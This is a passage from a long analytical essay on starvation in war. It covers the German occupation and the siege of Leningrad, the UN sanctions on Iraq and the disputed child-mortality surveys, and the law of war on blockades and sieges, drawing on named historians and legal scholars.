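Germany also needed peasants to sow the next crop, and force alone did not make them do it. From 1942, agricultural officials slowly began to make concessions, including a limited land reform. Otto Bräutigam, a German diplomat who had served in six posts in the Soviet Union, had recognized the problem before the occupation began. Gibbons (1977), who published Bräutigam's 1941 memorandum, concludes that Germany's political and economic aims in the east were incompatible, because Germany could not win the population's cooperation while taking its food.

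The occupation did bring Germany some benefit. *Food and Genocide* (Gerhard, 2009) cites an estimate that foreign supplies rose from 9.8 percent of Germany's food in 1938–39 to 14.8 percent in 1942–43. These figures cover all of occupied and allied Europe, so only part of the increase came from the Soviet Union. They also seem to leave out what the army ate on the spot.

### The siege of Leningrad

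Leningrad was the only major city in the northern deficit zone that the Germans cut off. It produced 11 percent of Soviet industrial output in 1939. On 8 September 1941, with Finnish troops holding the line to the north, Germany cut the city's last land link to the rest of the country, beginning a siege that lasted 872 days.

The siege of Leningrad was the closest the German campaign came to a blockade, but besieging armies normally use hunger to make a city surrender. On 29 September the German naval staff passed on Hitler's decision to destroy Leningrad and reject any offer of surrender, because Germany did not want to feed the city's people. The besieging commander, Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb, later stood trial before an American tribunal.

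### Ration cards in the first winter

The Soviet authorities had introduced ration cards in July 1941. They divided people into manual workers and engineers, office workers, dependants, and children under 12, according to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia's *Food Ration Norms*. By November they had reduced these to two levels for bread, which was often the only food they could supply. A Leningrad resident recorded the cuts in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Blockade Diary*. Converted from ounces, they were as follows:

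| Ration card | Bread per day from 13 November 1941 | Bread per day from 20 November 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 300 g | 250 g |
| Office worker, dependant or child | 150 g | 125 g |

Ordinary bread has about 2.3 calories per gram, so a worker's 250 grams would have contained about 575 calories and everyone else's 125 grams about 290. The real figures were lower because bakers mixed in substitutes for flour. Even the worker's bread supplied less than a fifth of what a working man needs.

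Ration priority can protect a group only if there is enough food for everyone in it. In Leningrad the worker's card entitled its holder to twice as much bread as other people, which must have saved some lives, but nobody could live on it for long. One diarist described supplementing rations with soup made from yeast and jelly made from carpenter's glue, and wrote that neighbours boiled the sugary soil around a burned-out food warehouse.

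How much food people were entitled to also depended on whether they were strong enough to collect it. A survivor told Centropa, an oral-history archive, that as a child they got 250 grams of bread a day at school and took some of it home to share. When the child became too weak to walk there, the authorities issued a children's card worth 125 grams.

### What the factories still produced

Leningrad's war production fell sharply, but hunger was only one of the causes. In the summer of 1941, before the siege began, the city sent many of its most skilled workers to fight. Bidlack (1991) estimates in *Workers at War* that about 67,000 factory workers joined volunteer divisions, many with almost no training. Tank builders from the Kirov works faced German tanks with old rifles or bottles of petrol. By the end of the year, nearly half a million workers, more than half of all workers in the city,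 had also helped build defences.

Soviet figures credit Leningrad with 713 tanks in the second half of 1941. Most of this production must have come before the worst of the winter, when the city's power stations shut down for lack of fuel. Bidlack says factories with their own generators were better able to keep supplying the front that winter. One was the Bolshevik works, which made steel and weapons and had expanded its power plant just before the invasion. Most factories without generators could make little or nothing, even if their workers were still strong enough to come in.

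The Soviet government also moved machinery and skilled workers out of Leningrad. It sent the city's tank builders to Chelyabinsk in the Urals, where they made the same heavy tanks. Backe's officials had assumed that Germany could abandon industry in the Urals, but the region became a centre of Soviet arms production. Cutting Leningrad off from coal, steel and electricity probably reduced its output more than starving its workers did.

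### Lake Ladoga and the evacuation

The besiegers never closed the route across Lake Ladoga, east of Leningrad. Boats carried supplies until the lake froze, and lorries began crossing the ice on 22 November 1941. At first they brought too little to prevent the famine, because the ice was thin and the roads leading to it were poor. But the authorities were able to raise the bread ration on 25 December, to 350 grams for workers and 200 for everyone else. By the time the ice melted in April, the lorries had delivered about 360,000 tons of freight, nearly three-quarters of it food.

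The lorries took people out of Leningrad on the way back. More than half a million left across the ice between January and April 1942, and about 1.7 million left by all routes from the summer of 1941 to the spring of 1943. The city's remaining food went further because so many people had left or died. Bidlack found that gardening and farming became the most important occupation for many factory workers in 1942. In January 1943 the Red Army opened a narrow land corridor, and a year later it ended the siege.

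Soviet investigators counted 632,253 deaths from hunger in the siege of Leningrad, a figure prosecutors used at Nuremberg. Bidlack considers somewhat more than one million civilian deaths the most reliable estimate. Part of the gap comes from deaths that went unregistered in the worst months because families were too weak to report them. The total also depends on whether researchers include refugees and people who died during or after the evacuation. The Soviet count is almost certainly too low, but a precise figure is probably impossible to establish.

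The Hunger Plan came closest to achieving its planners' aims in the prison camps and in Leningrad, where the German army could physically prevent people from leaving to look for food. It could rarely do so across the occupied territory as a whole.

### Why Germany began to feed some of its victims

By late 1941 the German army was losing many more men than its leaders had expected, and it drafted replacements from the factories that supplied it. Those factories then needed workers. Germany had captured more than three million Soviet men of working age and allowed most of them to die. At the end of October Hitler agreed to put the prisoners to work in Germany, but by then the vast majority were too ill or weak, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Ideology and Soviet Prisoners of War*. An army order in December acknowledged the problem.

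In January 1942 Hitler authorised better treatment of Soviet prisoners of war. Their rations rose slightly but stayed far below those of other prisoners and German civilians. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced Labor Soviet POWs January 1942 through May 1945*, the change brought the enormous death rate under control. The death rate rose again in 1943 and 1944, when hunger and disease killed prisoners doing heavy labour. More than a million Soviet prisoners died after the first wave of deaths.

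Backe himself came to accept part of the economic case for feeding people. In April 1942 his wife wrote in her diary that he thought Russian workers needed normal rations to do their jobs, and that this put him at odds with the agriculture department's official line. A year earlier he had counted these people only as consumers of food. He changed his view because Germany now needed their work, not because he had become more humane.

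German officials applied the same reasoning across the occupied cities. They fed workers through factory canteens, so that people had to keep working to eat. In the industrial south, they also used the canteens to stop workers from leaving. The total food supply did not rise to match, so higher rations for workers left less for everyone else. In 1943, officials in the central region tried to reduce the number of people entitled to any rations.

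Jews were at the bottom of this ranking. German officials called them "useless eaters" and used the food shortage as an argument for killing them. Gerlach argues that the shortage accelerated the murders, while Lübbers thinks it mainly gave officials a justification for crimes they had already planned. The labour shortage did not protect most Jews, even though many were skilled workers whom the German war economy could have used.

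## United Nations sanctions on Iraq, 1990–2003

On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. Sanctions lasted until May 2003. The Council did not set out to starve anyone, and from April 1991 it let Iraq buy food. But it also stopped Iraq from selling the oil that paid for its imports, and Iraq imported about 70 percent of its food. In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, announced survey results implying that half a million fewer young children would have died if child mortality had kept falling as it had before. Later surveys contradicted this, and some researchers who compared the surveys think Saddam Hussein's government faked the 1999 results.

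### What the Security Council banned

In Resolution 661 (1990), the UN Security Council ordered all states to stop trading with Iraq or sending it money. The ban exempted medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances, foodstuffs". A month later, in Resolution 666 (1990), the Council reserved the right to decide, alone or through its sanctions committee, when such circumstances existed. States could therefore legally send food only if the Council or the committee agreed that Iraqis needed it.

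The Council's first aim was to get Iraq out of Kuwait. Five months of sanctions failed to do this, and a coalition led by the United States then drove the Iraqi army out in a six-week war. On 3 April 1991 the Council set its ceasefire terms in Resolution 687 (1991), which changed the sanctions in several ways:

- Sellers could ship food to Iraq after notifying the committee.
- They could ship other goods for "essential civilian needs" if no committee member objected.
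- The ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for Iraq's victims and agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.
- The arms embargo would continue until the Council decided otherwise.

The strict ban on food ended after less than eight months, but Iraq still could not legally export oil. Oil had provided over 90 percent of the country's foreign earnings, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *Unsanctioned Suffering*. Foreign sellers could now supply wheat, but Iraq had very little money to pay for it.

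### How Oil-for-Food worked

The Council offered several times to let Iraq sell some oil to pay for relief. Saddam refused, and the Washington Institute, a think tank, identified control of the money as the main issue. In April 1995 the Council made a more generous offer in Resolution 986. Iraq agreed to talks in January 1996 and signed an agreement that May. The first food arrived in March 1997, almost two years after the resolution, and the first medicine in May. The Iraqi government caused much of this delay.

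The arrangement became known as the Oil-for-Food Programme. It worked as follows:

1. A company that wanted Iraqi oil applied to the committee through its own government, and UN-appointed inspectors checked the price.
2. The company paid the full amount into an account controlled by the UN.
3. The Iraqi government wrote a plan listing the goods it wanted and how it would distribute them, and the UN Secretary-General approved it.
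4. The government ordered the goods, and the committee reviewed the contracts.
5. The UN released payment after confirming that the goods had reached Iraq.
6. The government distributed the food as rations. In three Kurdish provinces in the north, which it no longer controlled, UN agencies ran the relief effort.

The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, reported that 72 percent of the Oil-for-Food money went to humanitarian supplies, 25 percent to compensation for the invasion of Kuwait, and the rest to UN administration and weapons inspections.

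Resolution 986 limited oil sales to a billion dollars every 90 days. Using the inquiry's percentages, this would have provided about $2.9 billion a year for relief, or less than $140 for each of Iraq's roughly 21 million people. The programme soon outgrew that limit. GAO's *Observations on the Oil for Food Program and Areas for Further Investigation*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, puts oil sales at more than $67 billion from 1997 to 2002, or about $11 billion a year. Iraq issued letters of credit for $38 billion of goods. By November 2002 it had received more than $10.6 billion of food, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme (2003).

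### Rations and political control

The Iraqi government began rationing food in September 1990, within weeks of the trade ban. Every household was entitled to wheat flour, rice, pulses, cooking oil, salt and tea, along with soap and detergent. By contrast, arms workers in wartime Germany got larger rations than other civilians.

In an article for MERIP, a publisher of research on the Middle East, the public health researcher Richard Garfield estimated that Iraq's total food supply fell from 3,500 to 2,300 calories per person per day between 1991 and 1996. The ration provided only part of that supply.

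| Year | Calories in the daily ration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1,770 | Garfield |
| 1994 | 1,130 | Garfield |
| 1996 | 1,200 | UN Office of the Iraq Programme |
| 1998 | about 2,000 | Garfield |
| 2002 | 2,200 | UN Office of the Iraq Programme |

In 1996, the ration supplied about half of the food available to the average Iraqi. People had to grow or buy the rest, and anyone too poor to do so would have gone very hungry. GAO reported that "average daily food intake" rose from 1,300 to 2,300 calories between 1996 and 2001. These figures probably cover the ration alone, since Garfield estimated that the total supply was already 2,300 calories in 1996.

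Children's nutrition improved as the rations grew. The UN office reported that, in the area under government control, acute malnutrition among children under five fell from 11 percent in 1996 to 5.4 percent in 2002, and chronic malnutrition fell from 32 to 24 percent. The 2002 figures were preliminary. The Independent Inquiry Committee, which the UN set up to investigate corruption in the programme, concluded in *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme* that the programme had reversed a worsening food crisis.

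The rations also made people dependent on the government, which gave them good reason not to offend the officials who fed them. The UN office estimated that 60 percent of Iraqis relied on the rations completely, and Britain made a similar assessment before the 2003 invasion.

Some evidence suggests that the government exploited children's deaths. Spagat (2010), in *Truth and death in Iraq under sanctions*, quotes a doctor who told a journalist after Saddam's fall that hospitals had kept dead children in the morgue until there were enough for a mass funeral, which officials used to denounce the sanctions. Parents who cooperated got 50 kilograms of rice and 50 of flour. People in the Kurdish north, by contrast, lost access to Baghdad's rations after the government withdrew.

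Spagat, an economist, thinks the sanctions probably helped Saddam consolidate his power. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much the rations contributed. The army had already crushed a Shiite uprising in the south in 1991, and fear of another massacre may have kept people quiet with or without rations.

### The bombing of power and water systems

Some of the suffering blamed on sanctions began with the air campaign of January and February 1991. Iraq could generate 9,295 megawatts of electricity in 1990. After the bombing, emergency repairs restored only 2,300. Garfield's figures show the effect on the water supply. Pumps lost power, the pressure in the pipes fell, and dirty water flowed back into them. Engineers had recorded 18 broken water mains between 1985 and 1990, and recorded 1,800 in the next six years. By 1996 Baghdad's water supply had fallen from 330 litres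 per person a day to 218.

Unsafe water can cause malnutrition even when there is enough food, because children with diarrhoea absorb less of what they eat. Infant formula mixed with unsafe water is especially dangerous. The Iraqi government added formula to the ration in 1997 against UNICEF's advice, and more mothers began to bottle-feed.

The bombing explains the collapse in 1991, but not why Iraq could still generate only 4,400 megawatts in 1998, less than half its pre-war capacity. Rebuilding required imported parts and oil revenue, and the sanctions restricted both. Gazdar and Dreze, in *Hunger and Poverty in Iraq*, wrote that the sanctions compounded the delayed effects of the war. The government's priorities also contributed. According to Garfield, it quickly repaired roads and bridges but gave less attention to water pipes, hospitals and power supplies.

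Drought worsened the shortage at the end of the decade. A UN mission led by the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) found that Iraq harvested 794,000 tons of cereals in 2000, about 34 kilograms per person, which was enough for roughly 300 calories a day.

### The surveys of 1991 and 1995

Iraq's records of births and deaths were too incomplete to measure child mortality, so researchers asked mothers when each of their children was born and whether the child had died. The researchers used the answers to calculate the *under-five mortality rate*, the number of deaths before the age of five per 1,000 live births.

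The International Study Team, a group of foreign researchers, carried out the first large survey in August and September 1991. It worked without Iraqi supervision, according to its own summary, *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991). Its interviewers, mostly Jordanian students, recorded 16,076 births and 768 deaths. The team estimated that under-five mortality had risen from 43 per 1,000 live births in 1985–90 to 128 in the first eight months of 1991, which meant about 46,900 excess deaths.

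This was the most independent of the early surveys, but it provides little evidence about the effect of sanctions. The eight months it covered included the war, two uprisings and a mass flight of refugees, and the death rate rose most in the Kurdish north, where there was heavy fighting. The team also had no date of death for many of the children who died.

In 1995 FAO organised a smaller survey in Baghdad, with interviewers supplied by the Iraqi government. By Spagat's account, the mortality rate rose from about 41 per 1,000 for children born in the five years before sanctions to 198 per 1,000 for those born in the five years after. Two of the researchers, Sarah Zaidi and Mary Smith Fawzi, applied this increase to the whole country, attributed all of it to sanctions, and estimated 567,000 deaths.

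The figure of half a million child deaths under sanctions became famous in 1996, when a television interviewer cited it to Madeleine Albright, then the US ambassador to the UN, and asked if the price was worth it. Albright replied that it was. She later regretted not challenging the number.

By then Zaidi had doubts. In 1996 she returned to 20 of the 64 neighbourhoods with an international supervisor and a Jordanian interviewer in every team. The teams confirmed only nine of the deaths reported in 1995 and could not fully confirm 65 others. They also found nine that had not been reported in 1995. The mortality rate in this survey was 38, less than a fifth of the earlier figure.

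Zaidi went back again in 1997 to see 26 women who had reported deaths in 1995 and then denied them. Nine returned to their original reports and 13 stuck to their denials. She also found four more miscarriages or stillbirths that interviewers had recorded as child deaths. Zaidi partly withdrew her original results and suggested that the true rate was between 38 and 198. She later told Spagat that some Iraqi interviewers had probably recorded deaths that never happened.

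### UNICEF's survey of 1999

UNICEF's survey was much larger and appeared more reliable. It covered 24,000 households in the centre and south, where about four-fifths of Iraqis lived, and 14,000 in the Kurdish north. Interviewers took a full history of every birth, and a panel of outside experts found no problems with the data. UNICEF had also published figures on child deaths in 1998, but a guide to the UN's reports on ReliefWeb says people took them less seriously, possibly because they came from the Iraqi health ministry.

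In the centre and south, the mortality rate rose from 56 in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99. The annual rate nearly doubled from 59 in 1990 to 116 in 1991, and reached 142 in 1998. In the north, it peaked at 128 in 1991 and had fallen to 68 by 1993.

The estimate of 500,000 deaths compares these rates with those expected if mortality had kept falling as it did before 1990. If mortality had instead stayed level, the excess would be about 400,000. The researchers who published this range attributed the deaths to the Gulf War and its aftermath, not to sanctions alone, but campaigners and politicians often omitted this distinction. Garfield relied on the same survey for his estimate of at least 300,000 excess deaths, so it is not independent confirmation.

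The survey's one serious vulnerability was that the Iraqi government provided the field staff in the centre and south, as it had in 1995. UNICEF supervised the work directly in the north.

### Why researchers think the data were false

The first doubts came from Iraq's 1997 census, which American officials obtained after the invasion. A working group for the UN's Oil-for-Food inquiry analysed it in 2005 and found that child mortality had risen by only about 10 percent, which meant 45,000 to 68,000 excess deaths from 1991 to 1996. The group suggested that the Iraqi government might have tampered with the UNICEF survey. But the census data contained serious errors too.

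The demographer Tim Dyson thought this suggestion far-fetched, arguing in *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990* (2006) that such a fraud would have required considerable expertise to get past UNICEF's experts. He accepted the UNICEF data and estimated that 670,000 to 880,000 more children than expected died from 1991 to 2003.

The Iraq Living Conditions Survey of 2004, which the UN Development Programme funded and a Norwegian institute helped to run, covered 21,000 households and found no jump in child mortality in 1991. This conflicted with Dyson's view. He pointed out that conditions were dangerous, the median interview took 83 minutes, and mothers had clearly left out many births. Even the organisers thought that child deaths were missing and re-interviewed every household, but the rates were still low.

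Missing deaths alone cannot account for the difference, however. In Dyson's own table, the average mortality rate for 1985–90 was 63 in the UNICEF survey and 38 in the 2004 survey. If mothers in 2004 had left out about the same share of deaths in every year, the ratio between the two surveys should have stayed similar after 1990. But for 1991–98 the UNICEF average was 117, while the 2004 average was 37. The 2004 rate was 60 percent of the UNICEF rate before sanctions and only 32 percent afterwards, so mothers would have had to leave out a much larger share of the more recent deaths.

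Further surveys by UNICEF and Iraqi authorities in 2006 and 2011, covering 18,000 and 36,000 households, also showed no large rise. Dyson changed his mind, and in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (2017), he and Cetorelli report that all three surveys put the mortality rate in the late 1990s at around 40. They call the 1999 survey "an especially masterful fraud".

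Spagat reached the same conclusion partly by comparing regions. He thinks it odd that mortality fell in the Kurdish north while it rose in the south, since both were under the same sanctions. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the north had good farmland, open borders and more help from relief agencies. A fourth survey, the Iraq Family Health Survey, published in 2008, is a much better test.

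| Under-five mortality rate in the 1990s | Centre and south | Kurdish north |
|---|---|---|
| UNICEF survey, 1999 | 130 | 68 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | 56 | 78 |

The two surveys roughly agree about the north, where Saddam's government had no control over the interviewers. In the centre and south, where the government supplied the interviewers, the UNICEF rate is more than twice the other survey's. The government wanted the sanctions lifted, so it had a clear motive to exaggerate the deaths.

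The evidence for fraud is strong but circumstantial. Nobody has identified who changed the data or how. Dyson and Cetorelli suggest it could have happened during the interviews or when staff entered the answers into a computer. The data might settle the question, but UNICEF has not released them.

*The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, a 2017 reply by the advocacy group Geneva International Centre for Justice, defends the original survey. It argues that UNICEF's staff knew about the risk of manipulation and worked with great care. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why UNICEF's later surveys produced different results. The group also cites UNICEF for a total of 1.5 million deaths, three times the number UNICEF announced in 1999.

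The UN lowered its estimates of Iraqi child mortality in 2009, but people kept using the old figures to support opposite conclusions. In 2010 Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, told the Iraq Inquiry that child mortality had fallen from 130 to 40 per 1,000 since the invasion, and credited the removal of Saddam. The inquiry's 2016 report treated the figure of 130 as greatly inflated.

Child mortality may still have risen briefly in 1991. The independent International Study Team found such a rise. Later surveys show only a slight increase that year, but they relied on mothers to date deaths from 13 or more years earlier, and errors in those dates could have spread a brief peak over several years. War, bombing and the uprisings would be enough to explain such a peak.

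### Deaths from lost progress

In an exchange with Spagat, the writer Emersberger pointed out that child mortality can remain level and still be much higher than it should have been. Mortality was falling quickly in most of the region, so if war and sanctions stopped Iraq's rate from falling, they caused deaths even without a sudden rise.

About 17 percent of Iraqis were under five in 2001, which implies around 800,000 births a year. A rough estimate of the loss can assume that the mortality rate stayed at 46, a later UNICEF estimate for 1990, until the end of 2002.

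| Assumption about what would otherwise have happened | Excess deaths, 1991–2002 |
|---|---|
| The rate would have stayed at 46 | none |
| It would have kept falling by 4 percent a year, as in the 1980s | about 100,000 |
| It would have matched Saudi Arabia's rate | about 140,000 |

Emersberger also arrived at about 100,000. Spagat did not dispute that progress had been slow, but he objected to the comparison with Saudi Arabia. Between 1980 and 1990 the Saudi rate fell from 89 to 43 and Iraq's only from 69 to 46, so Iraq was already falling behind. This is a good reason to prefer Iraq's own trend as the baseline. It is not an optimistic baseline, because Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s.

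A reasonable estimate is therefore that the 1991 war, the repression that followed, misgovernment, drought and sanctions together killed around 100,000 young children over twelve years. None of the surveys can separate these causes. Dyson and Cetorelli's data don't establish their claim that the sanctions were "a very small part" of the disasters Saddam brought on Iraq. They also point out that child mortality barely improved after the sanctions ended, and in 2010–15 it was still about twice as high as in neighbouring countries. This weakens the case against sanctions, though the violence after 2003 could also have held back progress.

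The dispute also leaves out everyone over the age of five. Cuba's experience suggests that this omission could matter. Cuba lost about half its food imports between 1989 and 1993, after the Soviet bloc stopped supporting it, and the United States tightened its embargo in 1992. Garfield describes how Cuba reserved milk for its youngest children and gave extra food to women and children. Its under-five mortality rate fell from 13 in 1989 to 7.6 in 1998, but deaths among people aged 65 and over rose by 15 percent, or about 7,500 excess deaths. Iraq's rations may similarly have protected children at the expense of older people, but there are no comparable figures to check this.

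### What happened to Iraq's weapons

The political scientists George Lopez and David Cortright argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2004 that sanctions and inspections together had kept Iraq from rebuilding its army and its banned weapons after 1991, largely by depriving the government of money. The main argument for the 2003 invasion, that Iraq still had such weapons, turned out to be false. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) likewise credits the programme with helping to sustain the effort to keep weapons of mass destruction from Saddam.

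Control of the oil money was probably the most important part of the sanctions. It kept most of Iraq's oil income out of Saddam's reach. According to a CIA investigation cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, the government earned $10.9 billion from smuggling oil and another $1.7 billion from kickbacks and surcharges on Oil-for-Food contracts. Together, these amounted to only about 19 cents for every dollar of oil that Iraq sold through the UN.

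Sanctions were only part of the reason Iraq's military weakened. The 1991 war destroyed much of its equipment, and UN inspectors dismantled weapons programmes until the inspections collapsed in 1998. The prospect of relief from sanctions also gave Iraq a reason to let inspectors in, so it is hard to say how much sanctions or inspections would have achieved alone.

Hunger itself seems to have contributed little to disarmament. Iraqis had more to eat from 1997, and Iraq had no weapons inspectors for about four years after 1998. If hunger had been holding back the weapons programmes, they should have revived as rations grew. They did not, which suggests that the arms embargo and the control of revenue mattered more. But these controls also caused hunger before Oil-for-Food began, because oil revenue had paid for both wheat and weapons.

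In her 2010 book *Invisible War*, the philosopher Joy Gordon criticised the United States for using its place on the sanctions committee to block civilian imports on the grounds that they might have military uses. The Geneva International Centre for Justice says that more than $5 billion worth of supplies were blocked in mid-2002. If so, they were worth about 13 percent of everything Iraq had arranged to buy through the Oil-for-Food Programme by the end of that year.

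Food was less open to such objections than equipment, because Resolution 687 treated it more leniently. Generators, pumps and chemicals can have military uses, but Iraq also needed them to supply clean water. Gordon's criticism doesn't depend on the figure of 500,000 deaths, because blocking a water pump could harm children even if the death toll was much lower.

### Why Saddam did not give in

Sanctions were much less effective as punishment than as a way to deny Iraq resources. Saddam kept his forces in Kuwait until a military coalition drove them out. He then spent years rejecting offers to let Iraq sell oil while his people went short of food. He remained in power until the 2003 invasion.

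Saddam Hussein also had reason to doubt that cooperation would end the sanctions. Lifting the export ban required the Security Council's agreement, so the United States could veto it. In October 1998 the US Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made removing his government official American policy. Promising relief in return for disarmament is unlikely to persuade a ruler who expects his enemies to seek his removal even if he complies.

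### How much Iraq can show about war economies

Iraq is a poor test of whether hunger can weaken a country at war. It was not at war for most of these years, apart from the six-week Gulf War in 1991, fighting with its own rebels, and occasional American and British air strikes. It had no large war industry that needed well-fed workers. The Security Council also wanted Iraqis to be able to eat, at least from 1991, while a government using hunger as a weapon would have tried to block the food that still got in.

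Iraq shows how a government can respond to a food shortage. It imported 70 percent of its food, a far larger share than Germany did in 1914, yet general rationing seems to have prevented mass death among its children. This was possible partly because the sanctions allowed food imports and the UN eventually let Iraq sell oil to pay for them. A country under a wartime blockade could not count on being allowed to import food or sell exports.

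American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 and took all of its major towns in less than a month. The Iraqi army's quick defeat is weak evidence that twelve years of sanctions had made it easier to beat, because it had also lost Kuwait in six weeks in 1991, after only five months of sanctions.

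## What the law of war says about starving civilians

For most of modern history the law of war let armies starve an enemy's civilians. A 1977 treaty banned the practice, and the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court made it a war crime. The ban is clearest when an army destroys crops or waterworks. Lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a blockade that cuts off soldiers, arms workers and their families together, the case that matters most for a war economy. No international court has convicted anyone of the crime.

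### From permission to prohibition

The Lieber Code, which President Lincoln issued to the Union army in 1863, stated the old rule. Article 17 allowed an army to starve "the hostile belligerent, armed or unarmed" if this made the enemy submit sooner. If a besieged commander sent civilians away to save food, Article 18 allowed the besieger to drive them back so that the food ran out faster.

The legal scholar Dannenbaum recounts in *Siege Starvation* that Allied lawyers briefly considered a charge of "deliberate starvation of civilians" after the First World War. The planned international prosecutions collapsed, and the crime never entered the law. The charge would have been awkward to bring in March 1919 because the Allies were still blockading Germany.

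After the Second World War, the Nuremberg judges convicted Nazi leaders of starving prisoners of war, forced labourers and people under occupation. Judges treated the starvation of civilians across a front line differently. In 1948, American judges trying members of the German High Command did not convict Field Marshal von Leeb, whose forces had besieged Leningrad, for the siege, though they convicted him on another charge. They relied on a textbook that accepted "the cutting off of every source of sustenance from without" as a legitimate way to take a defended place. They also declined to convict him for ordering artillery fire to stop civilians from leaving, and wrote that they might wish the law were otherwise.

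The textbook rule fits Leningrad badly. It assumed a besieger who wanted the town to surrender, and Hitler had decided to refuse a surrender.

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 changed little. An occupying power had to feed the people under its control, but a blockading power had to let essential food through only for children under 15, pregnant women and new mothers. It could block even this food if it had serious reasons to fear that the food would give the enemy's armed forces or economy a definite advantage. This exception was very wide, because almost any food gives such an advantage.

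Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, finally banned the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare. A second protocol did the same for civil wars. Article 54 of the first protocol forbids armies to destroy, remove or render useless the things civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock and drinking water, in order to deny people their value as food or drink. It has three main exceptions:

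- An army may destroy food that feeds only the enemy's armed forces.
- It may destroy objects that directly support military action in some other way, such as a tall crop that hides troops, unless this would starve civilians or force them to leave.
- A state defending its own territory may destroy supplies there out of imperative military necessity, as the Red Army did when it retreated in 1941.

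The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol. The US military accepts that the basic ban is customary law that binds everyone, but questions whether every detail of Article 54 is. In 1985 the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the protocol's rules on relief supplies might remove a besieger's traditional right to cut off all supplies.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, made it a crime to starve civilians "intentionally" as a "method of warfare" by depriving them of "objects indispensable to their survival". Prosecutors must prove the deprivation, but not that anyone died. The crime originally applied only to wars between states. The drafters appear to have dropped the matching rule for civil wars by mistake, although one Swiss official who later studied the records suspected political bargaining. The member states added the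 rule in 2019, but it applies only to those that ratify the change.

In May 2018, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2417, which condemned starvation as a method of warfare and warned that it may be a war crime. The resolution created no new offence or automatic penalty.

### A blockaded city that makes shells

Suppose a port has 500,000 inhabitants, including 20,000 soldiers and 50,000 people who make artillery shells. An enemy fleet and army cut off all supplies, including food. Their commander says the aim is to stop shell production.

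Workers who make shells are usually considered civilians, so their food is civilian food. The enemy may bomb their factory, even if this kills some of them, but it may not shoot them on their way home.

The first exception in Article 54 does not help the commander, because it covers only food used solely to feed soldiers. Soldiers make up 4 percent of this city and eat from the same stocks as their neighbours. The second exception covers objects that an enemy uses for something other than food, and bread is still food when it feeds workers who fill shells. Under this exception, the fleet could stop a cargo of fats bound for an explosives works to be made into glycerine, unless the city would starve without it. Nitrates are a harder case because they are used to make both explosives and fertiliser.

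But the detailed rule in Article 54 covers destroying or removing things, and a fleet that turns back a grain ship does neither. Dannenbaum accepts that the text is clearer about destruction than about blocked deliveries. The protocol also left parts of the older law of naval warfare in place. Lawyers therefore often turn to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, which legal and naval experts prepared between 1988 and 1994. The experts took part in a personal capacity, so the manual is influential but not a treaty.

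Rule 102 of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's manual prohibits a blockade if its sole purpose is to starve civilians or deny them other essentials. It also prohibits a blockade, even one not intended to starve anyone, if the expected damage to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage.

Almost nobody would violate the sole-purpose test if it were taken literally, because governments that blockade an enemy use hunger to get something else, such as a surrender, a treaty or fewer shells. Even Backe's purpose was to obtain grain. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Siege Within* describes a similar, classical view of land sieges, which allows starvation to result as long as the besieger is pursuing a military objective. It also cites research suggesting that Israel's military manual is stricter and may treat obstructing humanitarian aid as a method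 of starvation regardless of intent.

The test of excessive harm is more demanding, but it has no formula. If the blockade would probably kill 10,000 civilians and halve shell production for two months, nobody can calculate whether that is too many deaths. The city's policy of feeding shell-makers first would count against the commander, though, because the blockade would do a lot of harm for little early advantage.

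Rule 103 settles much of the example without any weighing of military advantage against civilian harm. If the city's civilians are short of food, the blockading side must let food through. It may search the ships and insist that a neutral state or an impartial body such as the Red Cross supervise distribution. Rule 104 requires it to let medical supplies through as well. Under the manual, the fleet can still keep out copper and explosives indefinitely.

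### Dannenbaum's reading and the narrower ones

Legal scholars disagree about what makes a commander guilty of the starvation crime. The narrow reading requires a commander to use civilian suffering as a weapon. Dannenbaum (2022), in *Criminalizing Starvation in an Age of Mass Deprivation in War*, argues that deliberately depriving civilians of what they need to survive is enough, whatever the commander hopes to gain. The two readings would probably treat the city as follows:

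| What the commander does | Narrow reading | Dannenbaum's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stops copper and explosives, lets food in | No starvation crime | No starvation crime |
| Stops all food to starve the garrison, knowing that civilians will starve too | Probably no starvation crime | Crime |
| Stops all food so that hungry workers make fewer shells | Crime | Crime |

The last row is closest to the theory of a starvation blockade. The workers are civilians, and the commander expects to cut output by starving them. A commander who admitted to this plan would have little defence even on the narrow reading. But commanders can say they were trying to starve the soldiers, and prosecutors would find it hard to prove otherwise.

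Sean Watts and Phillip Drew, who favour the narrow reading, rely on the words "method" and "intentionally". They argue that people use a method to achieve something, so civilian hunger that merely accompanies the starving of soldiers does not count. They also doubt that the ordinary ban on excessive civilian harm applies to sieges, because that ban covers "attacks", which the protocol defines as acts of violence. If they were right about both points, the law would do very little to restrain a besieger on land.

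Others on this side of the debate appeal to military necessity. Watts argues that attackers often lack the troops to storm a city. Françoise Hampson cites the common estimate that an assault takes three to five attackers for every defender, while a siege needs only one per defender. A besieger cannot control who eats food once it enters the city, so any food let in may feed the garrison. Yoram Dinstein called Article 54 "untenable in practice" for this reason. Hampson warned that if the law banned every siege, armies would still conduct them, but outside the law.

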